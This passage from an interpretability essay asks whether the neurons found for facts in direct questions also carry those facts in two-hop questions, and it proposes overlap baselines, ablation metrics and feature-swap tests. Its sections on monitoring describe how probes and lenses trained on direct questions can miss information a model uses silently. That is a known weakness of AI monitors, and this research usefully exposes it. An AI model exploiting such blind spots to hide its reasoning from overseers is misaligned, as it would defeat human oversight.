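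It would be better to compare the neurons for the first fact at "Caprice", where the model can begin to work out the manufacturer in both questions. A researcher could also use activation patching on the neurons found at "Caprice" in the direct question, replacing their activations in the two-hop question with those from the same two-hop question about the Toyota Corolla. If these neurons carry the first fact, the answer should move towards Toyota's chairperson. The question should put the car last, as in "The chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice is". In the possessive order that *Back Attention* uses, the shared opening words always produce identical activations, so finding the same neurons there would not support the assumption.

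### How much overlap to expect

If a researcher drew two sets of 25 at random from Mistral 7B's 458,752 neurons, the expected number of shared neurons would be

$$\frac{25\times 25}{458{,}752}\approx 0.0014$$

Random selection is the wrong baseline for overlap, because neuron searches don't select at random. Random selection would produce even one shared neuron only about once in 730 comparisons, but Wang and colleagues compared 6,000 pairs of distinct facts and found far more overlap.

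| Model | Neurons per fact, average | Shared by two facts, average | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.4 | 2.7 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.3 | 3.7 | 3 | 4 |

In Mistral, two different facts share about 700 times as many neurons as two random sets of 25 would. The Llama 3 figures contain an error, since the average cannot exceed 3.5 if the median is 3 and the maximum is 4. In all three models, though, a researcher who used random sets as the baseline would find significant overlap between the neurons of many unrelated facts. Balogh's recurring neurons in GPT-2 Small are an extreme case of this overlap.

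Wang and colleagues do not mention excluding pairs with the same relation or answer, and such pairs could account for some of the overlap. A two-hop question has the same relation and answer as the direct question about its second fact, so the test needs one baseline for the shared relation and another for the shared answer.

| Question compared with "Who chairs General Motors?" | What it has in common |
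|---|---|
| "Who is the head of General Motors?" | the whole fact |
| "Who chairs Toyota?" | the relation |
| "Who is Tony Barra married to?" | the answer, Mary Barra |
| "Where was Al Gore born?" | only the question format |

The first comparison gives a ceiling, since a two-hop question should not share more neurons with the direct question than a rewording does. The next two give a floor. If the direct question shares three of its 25 neurons with the Toyota question and two others with the question about Tony Barra, those five may have more to do with chairpersons or the name than with the fact. The last comparison shows how many neurons are useful for almost any question. For the first fact, the floor should also include another question about the same car, because both the direct and the two-hop question name the Holden Caprice.

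A researcher can then place the overlap *o* between the direct and two-hop questions on a scale from 0 (the floor) to 1 (the ceiling):

$$R=\frac{o_{\text{two-hop}}-o_{\text{floor}}}{o_{\text{ceiling}}-o_{\text{floor}}}$$

If the ceiling is 15 neurons, the floor is 5 and the two-hop question shares 13, then *R* = (13 − 5)/(15 − 5) = 0.8. The scale is useless when the ceiling is close to the floor. That could happen often, since Chen and colleagues found that the neurons for most facts in Llama 3 8B varied greatly with the wording. A researcher should report how many facts have this problem, because dropping them without comment would leave only the facts most likely to support the assumption.

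### Removing the neurons

The search divides a fact's neurons into three groups: those found only on the direct question, those found only on the two-hop question, and those found on both. The test then ablates each group during both questions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* mainly ablates neurons by setting them to their average activation, because setting them to zero may put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces. The paper also finds neurons on one set of examples and tests them on another, and this test should likewise use wordings that did not appear in the search.

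Counting wrong answers would make two-hop questions seem more dependent on the neurons than they are, because the model is usually less sure of those answers. It is better to measure how far the correct answer's score exceeds that of its strongest rival. If *m* is this lead in the intact model, *m*₋C the lead without group *C*, and *m*₀ the lead when every feed-forward neuron has its average activation, then

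$$\text{Damage}(C)=\frac{m-m_{-C}}{m-m_0}$$

Suppose the correct answer leads by 6 points on the direct question and by 1 point on the two-hop question, and *m*₀ is −4 for both. Removing a group of neurons lowers the lead by 5 points on the direct question and by 2.5 points on the two-hop question. The damage is 50% in both cases, although the direct answer is still correct and the two-hop answer is now wrong.

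The damage is one minus what *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls completeness. Faithfulness, a companion measure, is how much of the lead remains when a researcher keeps only the chosen neurons and sets all others to their averages. Using both measures can reveal backup neurons. If the chosen neurons can produce the answer on their own but removing them does little damage, other neurons must be able to do the same job.

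### What each explanation predicts

The figures in this table are invented and assume a ceiling of about 15 shared neurons and a floor of about 5. The damage figures are percentages, given first for the direct question about the second fact and then for the two-hop question.

| Measurement | Full sharing | Only first fact shared | Second copy | Query-dependent neurons | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
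| *Shared neurons, out of 25* | | | | | |
| First fact, direct and two-hop question | 14 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Second fact, two direct wordings | 15 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Second fact, direct and two-hop question | 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two two-hop questions ending in the same fact | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| *Damage to direct / two-hop answer* | | | | | |
| Removing direct-only neurons | 10 / 5 | 55 / 5 | 40 / 5 | 55 / 5 | 55 / 5 |
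| Removing two-hop-only neurons | 5 / 10 | 5 / 55 | 25 / 55 | 5 / 55 | 5 / 55 |
| Removing shared neurons | 60 / 55 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 |

Only full sharing would confirm the invariance assumption for both facts. The assumption would fail for the second fact if two direct wordings shared many neurons but the direct and two-hop questions shared few, and if removing each question's own neurons mainly impaired answers to that question. If even two direct wordings share few neurons, the assumption fails even without multi-step reasoning.

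Ablation alone cannot distinguish a shortcut from query-dependent neurons or from sharing of the first fact only, but comparing two-hop questions that end in the same fact can help. A second copy of the fact about General Motors should serve questions about the Holden Caprice and the Cadillac Escalade equally well, so the same late neurons should be selected for both. A direct association between the Holden Caprice and Mary Barra would not help answer the Cadillac question. In the column for sharing of the first fact only, the model identifies General Motors with its usual neurons but then finds the chairperson through neurons that vary from one two-hop question to another.

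The figures for a second copy are based on the assumption that the later copy also contributes to direct answers. This seems plausible because the deeper edits in *Locate-then-edit* also changed many direct answers. If the later copy doesn't contribute to direct answers, removing the two-hop-only neurons would leave the direct answer almost intact.

Results for a real model will probably vary between facts, so averages could mislead. An average overlap of 10 could mean that every item shares 10 neurons, or that half share 15 and half share 5. Even a small test of 40 items can detect large differences in average overlap. If the overlap has a standard deviation of 4 across items, the average has a standard error of 4/√40, or about 0.6. That is precise enough to distinguish an average of 14 from an average of 6, but not to interpret a difference of one neuron.

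### Compensation after ablation

The damage from removing a neuron can understate its importance if other parts of the network compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect on the answer. They warn that ranking components by the damage their removal causes may misrepresent how the intact network works.

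Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation after removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. It varied widely between prompts and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes exceeded the loss. They identify two of its causes. One is that some neurons normally suppress what an earlier component wrote, and suppress less once that component is gone. The other is the final normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its scores.

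Normalization can hide damage even if no other component changes. Suppose the final vector has 6 units in the direction of "Mary Barra" and 8 at right angles to it. Its length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves 0.6 in the name's direction. If an ablation removes 2 units from that direction, the length falls to 8.94 and rescaling leaves 4/8.94 = 0.45. Dividing by the original length would leave 0.4, so normalization hides about a quarter of the damage.

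Both studies removed parts of attention, so they don't show how strongly models compensate for losing a few feed-forward neurons. Such compensation could still distort the test. If a model compensates more on two-hop questions than on direct ones, neurons it normally uses for both will seem to matter only for direct questions.

Recording activations before and after ablation helps to distinguish compensation from a second copy of the fact. Two-hop-only neurons that already support the answer in the intact model are part of its normal route, while those that become active only after the ablation are a backup. A researcher can also repeat the ablation while freezing all later components and the scaling at their original values. This prevents compensation, but it also blocks the normal effects of early neurons on later ones. The query neurons in *ACE* would then seem unimportant, because they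 work by activating other neurons. Freezing only the components whose support for the answer rises after the ablation would be more informative.

### General damage and arbitrary cut-offs

An ablation may lower the scores on both questions by making the model worse at everything. The test should therefore ablate equally large groups of neurons from unrelated facts, matched for layer and for activation on the question being tested. It should also measure perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy on unrelated two-hop questions. If accuracy on the unrelated questions falls as much as on the Holden question, the neurons probably support two-hop reasoning in general.

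The limit of 25 neurons is also arbitrary. A neuron that ranks 25th on one question and 26th on the other counts as unshared, although its importance has hardly changed. Repeating the comparison with 10, 50 and 100 neurons would show whether the result depends on the limit, as the overlap in Ju and colleagues' study depended on their threshold. A researcher can also drop the limit for the two-hop question and calculate what share of its total positive attribution score belongs to the neurons found on the direct question. This share needs the same baselines, because a few neurons that promote "Mary Barra" in any context could account for most of it.

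## What a failure of the assumption means for interpreting model reasoning

Suppose the test showed that different neurons carry many facts in direct and two-hop questions. If the neurons that carry a fact in direct questions were inactive during a two-hop question, researchers could no longer infer that the model did not use the fact, since it might have recalled it through other neurons.

### Which inferences fall and which stand

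The shortcut rates in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* depend on that inference and would lose their basis. The size of the error depends on how often a model recalls a fact through neurons that the search missed. Let *s* be the true share of shortcuts among correct answers, and *q* the share of genuine two-step answers in which the missed neurons carry at least one fact. If the method classes all of these as shortcuts, the reported rate *f* is

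$$f=s+(1-s)\,q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{f-q}{1-q}$$

The table applies this to the reported rates without a chain of thought. The values of *q* are invented, since nobody has measured it.

| Model | Reported rate (*q* = 0) | True rate if *q* = 10% | True rate if *q* = 20% | True rate if *q* = 28% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 38% | 30% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39% | 32% | 24% | 15% |
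| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The true rates could also be higher than the reported ones. The formula assumes that the method catches every shortcut, but neurons that promote the name "Mary Barra" may be active during a shortcut too.

Ablation results would keep most of their meaning. If zeroing a group of neurons makes the model lose the Holden answer, and zeroing comparable neurons does not, the model needed that group for that question, however the researcher found those neurons. This would still not show that the group stores the fact. If the model still gives the two-hop answer after the researcher zeroes the neurons found with direct questions, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model may have taken a shortcut or recalled the fact elsewhere.

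Findings that don't rely on neurons would also hold. Models would still fail two-hop questions about facts they state correctly when asked directly, and edits would still change many direct answers without changing the multi-step answers that depend on them.

### Detectors built on direct questions

Researchers often explain how a model reasons by combining parts they identified separately. For example, they might use direct questions to find the neurons for the Holden Caprice's manufacturer and those for General Motors' chairperson, then explain the model's answer to "Who is the chairperson of the Holden Caprice's manufacturer?" as the first group feeding the second. If the model uses other neurons to recall the chairperson in the two-step question, this explanation includes neurons the model doesn't need and omits ones it needs. Testing additional direct questions would not reveal the mistake.

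Monitoring has the same weakness, because a probe trained to recognize a fact in direct questions could work perfectly there and still miss the fact when the model uses it as a step without stating it. A researcher could test this by training the probe on direct questions and applying it unchanged to two-hop questions. There is little published evidence from such tests.

Many studies find that a bridge entity is readable during a multi-hop question, but they usually train their probes on such questions. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), for instance, fits a separate probe for each loop, layer, hop and token position. Such probes show where an entity is readable, but they could succeed even if the model represented it differently at every hop, because each probe has to learn only one format.

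*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a more relevant result from a small network, in which a bridge entity's state from a direct question also worked inside a two-hop question. This suggests that the entity's representation transfers, but the network could not use a fact as the second step if it had learned that fact only from direct questions.

### Features instead of neurons

A defender of the original approach can reply that neurons are the wrong unit, because later layers receive the sum of the vectors that neurons write, and different neurons can produce the same sum. Suppose neurons E, F and G write the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each multiplied by the neuron's activation. In a direct question, E and F each have activation 2 and G is inactive, so the sum is (2, 2). In a two-hop question, only G is active, also at 2, and the sum is again (2, 2). If that vector represents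 General Motors, later layers receive the same representation in both questions, even though the questions share no active neurons.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for units of this kind in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers kept the original model's attention patterns and added error terms for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. They then traced how active features contributed to one another and to the answer, removed the minor contributors and grouped related features by hand.

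Researchers traced how a model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The trace led from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The researchers then checked this in the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the "Texas" features largely unchanged.

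They also traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention.

The swap is good evidence that the model uses the unnamed state as an intermediate step. But the California features came from another two-step prompt, so the experiment does not show that direct and two-step questions use the same features. To test that, a researcher could take the California features from "The capital of California is" and insert them into the Dallas prompt.

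The trace also contained direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so a shortcut and a two-step route supported the same answer at once. This is a problem for any method that has to classify each answer as using one route or the other, even if the neurons it relies on are reliable.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their published examples, which are the successes, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The substitute can also differ from the original model in how it reaches an answer. Feature splitting, in which several features each cover part of one concept, can hide shared mechanisms too. One of the Texas features, for example, responds to text about law and government in the state. If a direct question activated one Texas feature and a two-hop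 question activated another, the overlap would be low even if both features did the same job. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of shared mechanism they find as a lower bound. Similarly, if a safety audit using their present methods found no problem in a model, they would count that as only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

Learned features may not be a better unit than neurons. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, earlier comparisons disadvantaged neurons by using the feed-forward block's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. On the paper's grammar benchmark, using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method, they became as compact as circuits built from learned features, without the errors introduced by substituting learned features for the model's own activations. But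 a compact circuit uses few units to explain one behaviour, and a different question could still need a different small set, whether the units are neurons or features.

Training does not guarantee shared features either. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) argues that a network can learn the two direct tasks behind a two-hop question with "disjoint features" and then fail to combine them. It proposes adding training examples in which each bridge entity maps to itself. These examples encouraged the tasks to share structure and allowed even a one-layer model to solve new two-hop combinations. However, the paper describes the one-layer solution as a form of shortcut, so success on new combinations does not prove that a model reasons step by step.

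### Swapping an unspoken step

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, tests unspoken steps on a larger scale. Its method, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions in a model's internal state that make a particular word more likely, either immediately or later in the text. If *h*ₗ,ₜ is the state in layer *l* at position *t*, the researchers compute how a small change in it affects the final-layer state at the same and later positions, and average over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

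$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Researchers combine this matrix with the one that turns final states into word scores, which gives one vector per layer for each token in the model's vocabulary. Because these vectors come from ordinary text, researchers can apply the same ones to direct and two-hop questions.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the model's state with an "ant" component, the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

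If the "spider" vector contains a trace of "8", swapping it would change the answer directly. To check for this, the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers. Swapping the unstated step took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the step before it works out the answer.

The researchers also built a probe for each unspoken step by averaging the model's states over other prompts, which hinted at the same entity in different ways and asked different questions about it. The probes worked on the two-hop prompts, so they transferred from one set of indirect prompts to another. The researchers then split each probe into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the intended one on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the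 remainder. Much of what a probe detects may therefore have little effect on the answer.

The closest evidence about direct questions comes from experiments that swap an entity named in the prompt. Replacing "France" with "China" in the model's internal state changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The researchers also used the France and China vectors in a two-hop prompt where China was the unstated intermediate step. The same kind of vector can therefore influence answers whether the prompt names the entity or the model has to infer it, which supports the defender's reply.

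Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one of the answers. But the researchers made the swap at every position and across many layers, so it would have changed every copy that used the same direction.

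A model could represent General Motors the same way in a direct question and a multi-step one, but use different weights to get from the company to its CEO, Mary Barra. A shared representation of the company therefore would not settle where the model stores facts about it. A detector for General Motors can show that the model has identified the company, but not which stored fact it uses next.

Direct and two-hop questions may also depend on these representations to different degrees. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop prompts fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. The researchers count one-step factual recall, which direct questions require, among the tasks that do not need these representations. The evidence is mixed, because removing the vectors also greatly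 reduced accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, and the France swap changed answers to direct questions.

The same paper gives an example of a detector missing information that the model is using. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width. When they asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed one answer from 46 to 65. When they asked the model only to continue the passage, it broke its lines at about the right width, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens and the swap had no effect. Someone who had tested the lens only on the direct question would wrongly conclude that the model was ignoring line width as it continued the passage.

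A detector could also make the opposite error. While the model was continuing a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens, but replacing it with "French" did not stop the model from writing in Spanish. Both examples concern properties of the prompt text, so they do not show how often a detector would miss a fact stored in the weights.

### When only some facts keep their neurons

The assumption could also fail only in part. The experiments on small networks and on editing suggest that the first fact is more likely than the second to use the same neurons in multi-step reasoning as in direct questions. In that case, a low KN Score for the first fact would still be some evidence that the model had not identified General Motors in the usual way, but a low score for the second fact would be little evidence about whether the model recalled it.

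This would preserve more of the shortcut estimates than a complete failure would, because in most of the supposed shortcuts only the first fact fell below the threshold. Those cases would still need checking, since neurons that help produce the name "General Motors" could be less active just because the model doesn't have to output it.

Average scores are misleading if the difference lies between facts rather than between steps. Suppose half the facts keep their neurons at full activity, while the neurons for the other half become 20% less active because other neurons partly replace them. The average falls by 10%, which is within the range Wang and colleagues observed. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the model recalls every fact slightly less well, although it still recalls all of them.

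Researchers would then have to test each fact before interpreting its score, for example by ablating its neurons during several two-hop questions that use the fact. If most of the facts that pass are about countries or other favourable cases, a shortcut rate measured on them may not hold for facts that fail the test.
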